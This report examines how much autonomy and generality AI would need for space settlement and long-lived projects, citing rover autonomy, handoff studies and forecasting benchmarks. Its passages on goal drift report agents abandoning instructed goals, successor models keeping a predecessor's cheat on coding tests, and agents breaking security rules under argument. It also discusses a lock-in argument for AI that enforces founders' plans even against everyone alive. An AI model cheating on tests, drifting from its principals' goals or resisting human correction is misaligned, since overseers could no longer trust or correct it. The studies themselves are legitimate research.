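Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so no better equipment will shorten these delays:

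| Destination | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 1.3 seconds | about 2.5 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 44 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | about 4.2 years | about 8.5 years |

Crews on Mars will also have periods without contact, as Wu (2025) points out in *When Earth is a Pale Blue Dot*. In a NASA rehearsal on Earth, a crew in a mock Mars habitat worked with communication delays of 3 to 23 minutes and lost contact for two weeks halfway through the mission.

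Engineers use the term "time to criticality" for the time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm if nobody intervenes. Earth can deal with a problem only if:

time to criticality > 2 × one-way delay + time to find an answer + time to carry it out

Suppose a signal takes 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, experts on Earth need an hour to find an answer, and the crew needs ten minutes to carry it out. Earth can then help with any problem that gives the crew at least 114 minutes to fix it. If a leak will empty a room of air in half an hour, the settlement has to deal with it alone. A pump that will fail in ten days can normally wait for Earth's answer, but not if a two-week communications blackout has just begun.

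Delay therefore matters least for long-range decisions. Even at Proxima Centauri, settlers planning to spend a century changing a planet's atmosphere could wait eight and a half years for advice from Earth. Hein and Baxter also suggest sending improved AI software to a distant probe by radio, so the probe would not need all its planning ability at launch. Although delay is a strong reason to let machines close valves without permission, it is a weak reason to let them choose the settlement's goals.

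An urgent decision doesn't necessarily require general AI. A valve that does nothing else can shut automatically when the pressure drops, without waiting for approval from Earth.

### Remote Agent's two days in charge

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft millions of miles from Earth. Most spacecraft of the time followed timed lists of commands that engineers had written and checked. Remote Agent received goals instead, and worked out the commands itself. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how it worked:

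1. A mission manager took the goals for the next period from a long-range profile of the mission.
2. A planner turned them into a schedule that respected the spacecraft's limits.
3. An executive carried out the schedule and monitored each step.
4. A diagnosis program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of how it should behave. If they differed, it worked out what had failed and recommended a recovery.
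5. If the executive could neither follow nor repair the schedule, it put the spacecraft into a safe state and asked for a new plan.

Nayak and colleagues say that combining a long-range profile with short, detailed plans lets such a program run an extended mission with little human help. The program did not need general intelligence for this, but people had to supply its goals and rules.

The engineers simulated four faults, including a camera that would not switch off and a thruster that would not fire, and Remote Agent handled them all. Less than a day into the experiment, a real fault appeared when the program failed to turn off the engine. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a timing error between two parts of the software caused the failure. The team used information from Remote Agent to find the bug, judged it safe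 to continue, and met the remaining objectives in a six-hour run later that week.

The engineers had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. If those runs had matched flight conditions, they would have suggested a failure rate below about one in a thousand. The bug's appearance on the first day in space suggests that the tests had left something out. Realistic tests were scarce because the team could run only ten in four weeks on one of its best simulators. A settlement's software will have the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody can test it through decades of Mars conditions beforehand.

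Controllers could stop Remote Agent and take back control of the spacecraft at any time. Nayak and colleagues say this was important in persuading the mission's managers to allow the experiment.

### How Perseverance drives itself

Perseverance, a NASA rover that has been on Mars since 2021, routinely uses limited autonomy. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, report that it had driven about 42 kilometres by December 2025, and they describe over 90% of this as autonomous. By their breakdown, the rover steered itself around obstacles for 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth, without checking for hazards, for another 23%. Its longest drive in one day was 411.7 metres, all but about nine of them in the obstacle-avoiding mode.

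The rover also adjusts its own schedule. Until October 2023, it started activities at times people had set in advance. Since then, an onboard planner has adjusted the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity really takes, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

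This kind of autonomy is less reliable on unfamiliar ground. Perseverance tracks its movement by comparing features in successive camera images, which works 99.83% of the time. In late 2024 it reached a stretch of about 75 metres so featureless that the method failed 34 times, accounting for 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025.

The engineers turned off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground there was firm and that the rover could free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The rover's software had no way to decide that this was a good time to relax a safety rule. But a stationary rover was in no danger, so people on Earth had time to decide.

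### The route that Claude planned

In December 2025, JPL's engineers had Claude plan two of Perseverance's drives. People normally plan drives by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover finds its own way between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the rover's own navigation cannot plan very far ahead because the rover can see only what is in view from where it stands.

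The engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude studied images from orbit and maps of the slopes, joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised and revised the result. It also wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The team then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

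Human drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time they spend planning routes.

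The general system in this arrangement had very little autonomy, because it stayed on Earth and people checked its work. The rover was autonomous but narrow. Together they crossed a field of rocks on Mars, so driving there, at least, does not require one machine to be both general and autonomous. However, two short drives are too few to show how often Claude would make a dangerous mistake.

### Crews that cannot call for help

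A settlement has an advantage over a rover because people live there, and NASA's plans for Mars crews rely on this. *From Space to Street*, a NASA presentation, describes a plan in which onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, the crew handles problems that take flexible thinking, and Earth manages everything that is not urgent.

NASA has also asked companies about tools for diagnosing faults that nobody anticipated. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*, the tools would combine physical models, expert knowledge and machine learning, and the crew would lead the response. NASA made the request for planning only and had not offered a contract.

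About 15 to 20 specialists in the front room of mission control support a crew today, and a small crew at a settlement cannot know everything they know. An assistant with broad technical knowledge could provide much of the missing expertise and still leave decisions to the crew. It would have to run on computers at the settlement, because the crew would need it most when they could not reach Earth.

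Some robots will have to work when nobody is there. NASA's plans for the Moon include vehicles that operate between crewed missions, robots that handle cargo, and safeguards for machines working near people (NASA, 2025). NASA has also added nuclear power to these plans, partly to develop the technology for Mars.

### Four kinds of interstellar probe

For journeys to other stars, Hein and Baxter distinguish four kinds of probe by what they have to do:

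| Probe | Job | Intelligence it is said to need |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a planned science mission and make spare parts to stored designs | Similar to that of existing spacecraft |
| Philosopher | Devise its own research, test hypotheses and make some use of local materials | Able to learn from what it finds and to design new equipment |
| Founder | Build a habitat for people, and perhaps alter a whole planet | Broad abilities at or above the human level |
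| Ambassador | Make first contact with an alien intelligence | Advanced language and social understanding |

They compare probes using a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected success at each goal in each environment, weighted by how likely or important that combination is. In their example, an agent that scores 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total as one that scores 0.4 on a single goal. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the total whether a machine is a generalist or a specialist.

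Hein and Baxter argue that an Explorer's score would approach zero in environments very different from those it was trained on. That was a reasonable view of 2018 software. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were working out the rules of most of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, although these games are far simpler than a planet.

The Founder is the best example of why space settlement might need autonomous general AI. In one version it carries frozen embryos, builds a home and raises the first generation of children without any adults. A sick child cannot wait eight and a half years for advice, and nobody can write down in advance everything a parent will need to know. A project that chooses this plan needs a machine with high autonomy and something like human generality. It could instead send adults on a world ship, where generations live during the voyage, though Hein and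 Baxter expect that to be extremely expensive.

Even then, the length of the voyage does not create the need. Hein and Baxter's own design switches off the main AI between the stars, because the probe has no sunlight there to power it. Simpler systems would have to look after the probe for those decades.

The AI's hardware must also survive. Perseverance carries a commercial processor that is much faster than its main computers but has no protection against radiation. Engineers found at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory. They wrote software that avoids the faulty areas, repeats an important calculation and compares the answers. An AI meant to guide a settlement for a century will need many workarounds like these, and somebody will have to make replacement chips.

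### Factories that build factories

A settlement that makes its own machines can grow exponentially, rather than only as fast as ships can deliver them. Some advocates expect this local manufacturing to need very capable AI.

The basic logic of a self-replicating machine, which Hein and Baxter take from the mathematician John von Neumann, does not require intelligence. One part of the machine copies a set of instructions, and the other follows them to build new versions of both parts. The result is a second machine with its own instructions, which can do the same.

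In 1980 a NASA summer study applied this idea to the Moon. It described a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that would mine lunar soil, refine it, make parts and assemble a copy of itself in about a year. If every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years.

At that rate, small gaps in what the factory can make lead to large imports. If each new factory needed 5% of its weight from Earth, perhaps in computer chips and precision bearings, the 512 factories built in the tenth year would need 2,560 tonnes of imports, over 25 times the weight of the original seed.

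*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger et al., 2013) proposes growing the industry in stages instead. The first machines would be simple and could not fully reproduce themselves. Each generation would make more of the next one's parts, while Earth kept supplying whatever was still too difficult to make. The paper estimates that about 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over roughly 20 years, could be enough to start a self-sustaining industry.

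People on Earth would operate the early machines on the Moon by remote control, since the signal delay is only 2.5 seconds. The machines would become autonomous later, so that the industry could spread to the asteroids. This plan doesn't require anyone to build a general machine before starting, and the operators would learn which jobs can safely be automated. The same approach would be much slower on Mars, unless the operators lived there.

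Hein and Baxter think the hard part for an AI is adapting the design to local materials. People can make that easier by choosing processes that work with many kinds of rock, such as sintering, which uses heat to fuse loose grains into a solid. High-purity metals, by contrast, need specialised processes. Sintered parts may be weaker, so a settlement would be accepting heavier or less durable equipment in exchange for a factory that takes less intelligence to run.

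### A Mars settlement, job by job

The table applies these distinctions to an inhabited settlement. Its reaction times, ratings and minimum requirements are rough judgments, not NASA specifications.

| Job | Time to react | Novelty | Who can supervise | Least autonomy and generality that would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport schedule | Months; good launch dates come about every 26 months | Low | Planners on Earth and settlers | Little autonomy, narrow: a scheduling program whose plans people approve |
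| Life support | Seconds to hours for a fire or leak; weeks for slow wear | Usually low, occasionally high | Crew; Earth for slow problems | Much autonomy, narrow: automatic controls, with people and a general assistant for unexplained faults |
| Mining and repair | Minutes to weeks; many machines can stop safely | Medium to high | Crew, or Earth while the machine waits | Moderate autonomy and generality: robots that finish a set task and stop when unsure |
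| Expansion | Years | High | Settlers and Earth | Little autonomy, high generality: people who decide with a general assistant's help |
| Government | Days to decades | High | Settlers | No machine autonomy; an assistant may give advice |

Expansion and government need long-term planning the most, and they also leave people the most time to think. Settlers could plan expansion with adaptive pathways, as the Thames planners do, and have an assistant compare the options. In government, the settlers' right to choose their own goals matters more than speed or technical skill.

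These judgments are most likely to be wrong about life support. An unfamiliar fault might develop in minutes while the crew is asleep or ill, and automatic controls might make it worse. A more general system with authority to act could then save lives, although it would not need a goal that outlasted the emergency.

A settlement can often keep reserves that give people time to respond, as an alternative to more autonomy. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, so a reserve of about 1.2 tonnes would last 100 settlers two weeks. If the oxygen plant failed, they would have time to repair it and ask Earth for help, even after a short communications blackout. They would still need a backup way of removing carbon dioxide, and the reserve would not help in a fire.

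The period before the first settlers arrive is harder, because robots may have to assemble a power station and a habitat with nobody nearby. If they can stop safely, their lack of generality mainly causes delay. Suppose they meet 300 problems they cannot solve, and each one stops all work for a Martian day while Earth replies. The total delay would be about ten months, well within the 26 months between launch dates. A more general machine would finish sooner, and a project might reasonably pay for that. Such a machine is necessary only for steps that are urgent, unfamiliar and impossible to pause, so engineers should look for those steps first and try to change the design to avoid them.

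## Keep a project on course across generations

A settlement can divide its work sensibly between people and machines and still be abandoned in its fiftieth year because whoever is in charge would rather spend the money elsewhere. The founders will be dead by then and their first machines scrapped, so whatever carries the goal forward has to outlast both.

A few institutions have kept the same project going for centuries. The water board of Rijnland, in the Netherlands, has maintained dykes and drainage since the thirteenth century. It taxes the people whose land would otherwise flood, so each generation pays for protection it can see. At the Ise shrine in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt the main buildings about every 20 years since the seventh century, except for a gap of more than a century during a period of civil war. A carpenter can learn the work at one rebuilding and teach it at the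 next. These examples show that an institution can pursue a goal for centuries, but most institutions founded that long ago have disappeared, so we can't tell from two survivors how often this happens.

### Two plans to bury nuclear waste

In 1983 Finland's government set a schedule for choosing a nuclear waste burial site by 2000 and starting to use it in 2020. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes the steps that followed. In 1994 parliament banned the export and import of spent fuel, so the country's two nuclear operators had to dispose of theirs in Finland. They set up a joint company, Posiva, which chose a site at Olkiluoto in 1999. The local municipality had the right to refuse but agreed. Parliament backed the plan in 2001, on condition that Posiva confirm its findings about the rock at the depth where the waste would be buried.

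The operators pay into a state fund that is separate from the government's budget, so the money should still be there if a company fails or a minister wants to spend it elsewhere. OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* reports that the government granted the repository, Onkalo, an operating licence on 22 October 2026. The licence runs until 2070, but Posiva expects to keep burying waste into the 2120s, so a later government will have to decide whether to renew it. Posiva must also submit a safety review every ten years, according to Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*.

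About five generations have to keep work at Onkalo going until the tunnels are full. The state then takes over the sealed repository, and copper, clay and rock contain the waste, so nobody has to hold to a goal for 100,000 years. The project's success is still incomplete, because the nuclear regulator has yet to approve the start of operations and the project is already six years late.

The United States began at about the same time with many of the same advantages. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the federal government to start taking spent fuel by 1998 and charged nuclear power companies a fee to pay for it. But in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and in 2002 it overrode Nevada's objection. The department applied for a licence in 2008. The next administration tried to withdraw the application, Congress stopped the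 funding, and the department closed the office that ran the project after spending about $15 billion on it.

The law, the records and most of the money outlasted the project. The fund held tens of billions of dollars, but the department could spend it only if Congress approved the spending each year. Millions of documents remain in a government library, and the regulator's staff later found that the design met most of the regulatory requirements. The project lacked the consent of its neighbours and protection from a change of government. Two cases are too few to prove that these factors explain the different outcomes, and Olkiluoto already had a nuclear power station, which probably made consent easier to get.

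### How often large projects go to plan

Even Onkalo's delay is unremarkable by human standards. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports how many did at least as well as promised:

| What the project achieved | Share of projects |
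|---|---|
| Met its budget | 47.9% |
| Met its budget and schedule | 8.5% |
| Met its budget and schedule and delivered its benefits | 0.5% |

Nuclear waste stores had the worst average cost overrun of any project type, at 238%, so on average they cost more than three times the estimate. Solar power had the smallest, at 1%. Flyvbjerg thinks this is largely because solar farms consist of one simple module repeated many times, which is an argument for building a settlement from repeated modules too.

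A project can miss a promise and still succeed, as when a repository opens late but contains its waste. Some of the promises were also unrealistic from the start, because planners are often too optimistic or understate the cost to win approval. But this is the record an AI system has to beat. A system that kept all three promises on a tenth of its projects would do so 20 times as often as people have, even though it would break at least one promise on the rest.

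### Handing over to the next model

If a project replaces its AI model every year or two, it will use 50 to 100 models in a century. It could keep an old one, but would miss later improvements. Continuity would therefore depend mostly on files and on the people and institutions that maintain them.

Moving an agent's files is the easier part of keeping a project on course across generations. Zhao and Zhao (2026) describe a system that stores an agent's identity, memory and code separately from the model that runs it in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*. When they moved one agent to a different host and replaced OpenAI's Codex with Claude, the agent kept its memory and the record of its past tasks.

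It is harder to pass on what the previous agent had learned. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small game-like worlds with hidden rules. In the basic version, eight agents each played one "life" in turn, then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared them with a single agent that played all eight lives and remembered everything. All six models learned less when passing notes than when playing as a single agent. For most of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life.

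Liu then varied what the agents could see. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of five, in the later lives on the ten worlds where the chain lost most:

| What the agent had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every life | 4.24 |

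A new agent given the full record did as well as the agent that had done the earlier work. Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. Agents usually left observations they could not explain out of their notes, so later agents could not combine those observations with their own. Asking agents to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open did not help.

A long project should therefore keep its raw records, including odd readings that nobody understands yet, and write each new summary from them. This will be harder than in Liu's experiment, because a century of records will not fit in a context window and someone will have to choose what the writer sees. The newcomers were also fresh copies of the same model, so the experiment provides little evidence about switching to a different one.

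In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested six receiving models on 1,039 tasks. A structured hand-over record helped all six find relevant evidence and helped most continue the work. The models that were best at finding evidence were not the best at continuing the work, so a project should test a possible successor on both.

### Agents that drift, and agents that inherit drift

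A successor that has all the facts may still pursue the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as making a profit, while news stories and emails pushed the models toward a conflicting one, such as cutting carbon emissions. Each run lasted 30 trading quarters, or seven and a half simulated years, and the researchers repeated each one with 20 random seeds.

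They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments with those it made when nobody pressed it to change. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift fell a great deal when the instructions told the agents to ignore emissions completely. With strong instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

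In another version, the agent first had to pursue the competing goal as a means to its real one. The longer it did so, the more it drifted from the real goal afterwards. A settlement that mines for 20 years to pay for its farms could drift away from farming in the same way.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and all of them resisted the pressure for 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which an older one, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably in every version of the test. Some of the others recognised the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but did not sell the wrong ones. A new council could make the same mistake by paying for greenhouses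 while leaving the mines running.

Later models still have this weakness. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models took over sessions in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. They passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. In 44 of 165 coding takeovers, the final code still contained the cheat, often after the new model had noticed it and said it was wrong.

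The content of a goal also affects how well an agent keeps to it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 coding tasks in a row and a written rule to follow, and put arguments against the rule in the code comments. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini broke it increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth task. Rules that favoured security held much better. Founders should not count on an agent to keep a rule that conflicts with its training.

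These runs involved a few dozen decisions at most, whereas a council that met monthly for a century would hold 1,200 meetings. There is also no agreed way to measure drift, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out. The experiments do suggest that, as a precaution, a new model should compare the current state of the work with the original goal before it reads its predecessor's account of the project.

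### Could general AI hold a goal for a million years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI could keep institutions to a goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for tool AI in 2012, had earlier called his own treatment of this idea "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. The 2022 paper makes the case in much more detail. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

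1. Computers can store a detailed description of a goal without losing any of it, by keeping copies in many places and repairing damaged ones from the rest. This assumes that the copies do not all fail together.
2. The stored material can include a mind to interpret the goal, such as an AI that shares the founders' values or a simulation of a founder's brain. The institution can consult an unchanged copy whenever the goal's meaning is unclear. This assumes that the mind really has those values and can understand a world its makers never saw.
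3. AGI can do all the institution's work. Human institutions change course because leaders die, staff have aims of their own and rivals take over. Copies of a loyal AI would not die or disagree in this way. This assumes that developers can make such an AI reliably loyal.
4. The copies can check one another for drift and restart any that have changed. This assumes that they can detect small changes and that the checkers do not drift too.
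5. If the institution is strong enough to defeat every rival, nothing on Earth can stop it. This assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers support it, or that it has overcome them.

The argument is strongest on exact storage. Suppose a project keeps five copies of its founding files, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces lost copies at the start of each year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion, and the chance of that happening at any point in a million years is about one in 10,000.

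Loyalty is much less secure, because nobody can yet reliably confirm what goals a model has. An institution of this kind would preserve a mistake just as well as the founders' real intentions. Cohen and colleagues would ban the long-term planning agents that such an institution needs.

A copy of a mind stored in 2030 and restarted in 2130 would know nothing about the century in between, so someone would have to brief it. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that the briefing could pass on the drift that the restart was meant to remove. If the copy learned about the new world for itself, that might change it too. The economist Robin Hanson has made a related objection that large software systems "rot", meaning that they become harder to adapt as people keep modifying them.

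If these problems can be solved, this argument is the best reason to think that a very long project would benefit from something only autonomous general AI can provide. The argument is stronger for a project lasting a million years than for one lasting a hundred, since people have already kept institutions going for centuries.

Much of the benefit also doesn't require autonomy. A council could keep an assistant trained on the founders' papers, ask it what the founders would have thought of a new proposal, and still make the decision itself. An autonomous system could continue the founders' plan even if everyone alive wanted to stop.

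### When a later generation wants a different plan

A project's founders might want that power if they expect their descendants to be lazy or short-sighted. But the descendants will know more than the founders did. They may have found that the soil is poisonous, or that a better site lies 50 kilometres away. They may also want something different from life, and they will have to live with the result.

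The law already limits how far people can bind later generations. For example, English and American courts can redirect the money in a charitable trust when its original purpose becomes impossible. Onkalo's ten-yearly reviews and the Thames planners' updates give later generations regular opportunities to change course. A machine that enforced the original plan would remove those opportunities.

It is hard to allow deliberate changes without letting the project drift. One solution is to make some parts of the plan harder to change than others. A council might change building methods by an ordinary vote, but change the settlement's purpose only by two large majorities several years apart. The council should record its reasons for each decision so that a later council can tell whether they still hold. An AI adviser with no power to block decisions could warn the council that 20 small ones together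 amounted to a change of purpose.

An agent that works for such a council must accept properly authorised changes and resist unauthorised ones. Menon and colleagues tested something close to this by reversing the goal in an agent's instructions after 15 quarters, without drawing attention to the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Announcing the change might have helped the models that failed, but an agent that scores well for sticking to its goal may just be bad at noticing new instructions.

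### The hardest case: people born on the way

On a world ship, whole generations would live and die between stars. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies (i4is), a British non-profit, held a competition to design a ship for a 250-year voyage and announced the winners in *Project Hyperion* (2025). Davies's *Project Hyperion Competition Results* (2025) says the teams had to show how the people aboard would retain their culture and technology. Centauri Dreams' *Generation Ships and their Consequences* (2025) reports that one entry, Chrysalis, would first have several generations of prospective crew live in Antarctica. My Modern Met's *This "Generational Spaceship" Would Transport Thousands of People* adds that AI would help the people aboard govern themselves.

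*World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) says that nobody knows how many people a ship would need to pass on all the necessary knowledge. The skills needed to found a settlement on arrival are especially at risk, because nobody will have practised them for centuries. To apply the Ise carpenters' solution, the crew would build something like a settlement aboard the ship every 20 years.

Machines would have to do much of the maintenance. Hein and colleagues estimate that a ship with 85% reliability would need a component replaced every 20 seconds, or about 1.6 million a year, and that one with 99.99% reliability would need three replaced every second. They conclude that this work probably needs an advanced AI. That AI would need a lot of autonomy and perhaps considerable generality, but it would not have to decide the ship's destination or purpose.

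Hein and colleagues also doubt that people born mid-voyage would see themselves as on a mission, since the ship would simply be their home. Schwartz argues in *Worldship Ethics* (2018) that such a voyage risks exploiting these people, and that nobody should launch one unless those born on board will be free to choose their education, their work and whether to have children. The philosopher Neil Levy raises a similar worry in *Would it be immoral to send out a generation starship?* (2016). Critics of the Amish object that taking children out of school early narrows their future, and Levy thinks those critics should be far more troubled by a starship.

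An autonomous AI that held them to the founders' plan, as described in the lock-in argument, would make this worse, because the passengers had never agreed to the plan and could not leave.

Designers can reduce the conflict before launch by planning for more people, though this makes the ship heavier. In one simulation that Hein and colleagues describe, a population with only 98 founders stayed healthy for more than 6,000 years, but it relied on strict rules about who could have children and when. Hein and colleagues prefer separate villages of about 1,000 people, several to a ship. A larger community could survive without controlling its members' families so closely, and it would still know how to run the ship if a few engineers chose other careers.

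## Design a test of planning over decades

Fully testing whether an AI system can run a fifty-year project would take fifty years, and the system would be obsolete long before the test ended. Forecasting research has the same difficulty. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the ideal study would try several methods on many long-range forecasts but would take at least ten years to produce results. Anyone who wants an answer sooner has to use a substitute.

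### Substitutes for waiting

A simulator can run through decades in a few hours, then repeat them with different random events. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had agents play Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. One way to win is to develop technology and complete a series of space projects. The agents won 3 of 23 games. They were instructed to check their progress towards victory every 20 turns, but did so only every 30 to 75. They also carried out only about half to two-thirds of what they had planned for the next ten turns, although they may have had good reason to drop some of the rest.

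An agent can do well in a simulator without planning well if it already knows the rules or finds a flaw in them. For example, models' training data may include advice on Civilization strategy. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays a supplier and can reward an agent for unrealistic promises, which is partly why Chen and colleagues made the customers in CEO-Bench follow fixed rules. The best protection is to vary the rules between simulated worlds and keep the test worlds secret.

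In a historical replay, researchers give a model the information that planners had at a past date, such as 1913, and compare its forecasts with what followed. This works only if the model knows nothing about later events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that telling a model to ignore what it knows still leaves a 52% gap between it and a model that does not have that knowledge.

The cleaner method is to train a model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues did this in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), using books and records from 1700 to 1913 and removing library stamps and other modern additions. But later knowledge is hard to keep out. They report that another group's model, with a 1930 cutoff, correctly named the American president of 1936.

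Models trained this way are also weak. The 1913 model correctly answered 43% of a set of easy science questions, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with more recent cutoffs that perform almost as well as LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. A clean replay therefore tests much weaker models than the ones in dispute.

Web search can reveal later information, because someone may have updated a page without changing its date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) guards against this with a date filter on searches, a language model that checks for leaks, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that give the answers. But even a perfect replay cannot show what would have happened if the planners of 1913 had chosen differently.

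Forecasting scores avoid leakage if the events haven't happened yet, but they don't measure whether a system acts on its forecasts. A system could earn an excellent score for correctly warning that an oxygen plant will probably fail within two years, even if it never ordered a spare part. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that using forecasts in decisions may now be harder than making them.

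The most realistic substitute is a real project that lasts for months. For example, an agent could run a community greenhouse for nine months while the researchers delay a delivery in the third month and replace the model and half the staff in the sixth. But at $50,000 a project, running 170 projects for each of four arrangements would cost $34 million, and nine months is still too short for most long-range mistakes to appear.

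### Forecasting a few months ahead

The best AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as professionals do. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares the two. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The professionals' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

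The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench, a separate test, gave a similar result in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the human forecasts dated from 2024.

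In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison. It says the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better. It also says an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so some systems may be copying the market. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections help in designing a fair test. The human baseline should be recent, and people should be able to confer and update their forecasts.

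### From months to decades

The Metaculus Cup, which an AI system won for the first time in September 2026, covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test of this view.

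Some human forecasts are old enough to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, used forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, which borders would change. The main measure was the Brier score:

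(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, the averages were 0.097 and 0.092, which is no real difference. Error also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as forecasts looked further ahead, so accuracy lasted longer on nuclear weapons, where expertise helped.

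This is weak evidence that skill carries over from short periods to long ones. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose questions about things that change slowly. Some things about a settlement will also be easier to predict than others. The wear on its pumps, for example, is probably more predictable than whether its people will want independence from Earth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a larger study, a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks facing humanity by 2100. Their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had no significant correlation with their views on the long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters did not share a distinctive view of the future that others could adopt. This does not prove that short-range skill is useless over decades,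 because nobody knows yet whose long-term views were right.

Tetlock and colleagues ran into the same problem with nuclear war. The experts had better scores over 25 years, but on average they put the risk over 100 years at 40%, almost the same as the other forecasters' 42%.

Short-range scores are therefore better for ruling systems out than for certifying them. Nobody should trust a system to plan for the harvest in 2076 if it cannot forecast next year's, but a system that passes that test may still fail over decades because it will face changes that no recent question covered.

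One part of long-range skill can be tested today. If an accident has the same independent probability f of happening each year, its probability over T years is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 1% yearly risk becomes a 63% risk over a century. A tester can ask a model for the yearly risk in one conversation and the risk over a century in another, then check whether the two answers are consistent. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but a model that gives 1% both times will badly underestimate the risk a settlement faces over the century.

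### What existing benchmarks leave out

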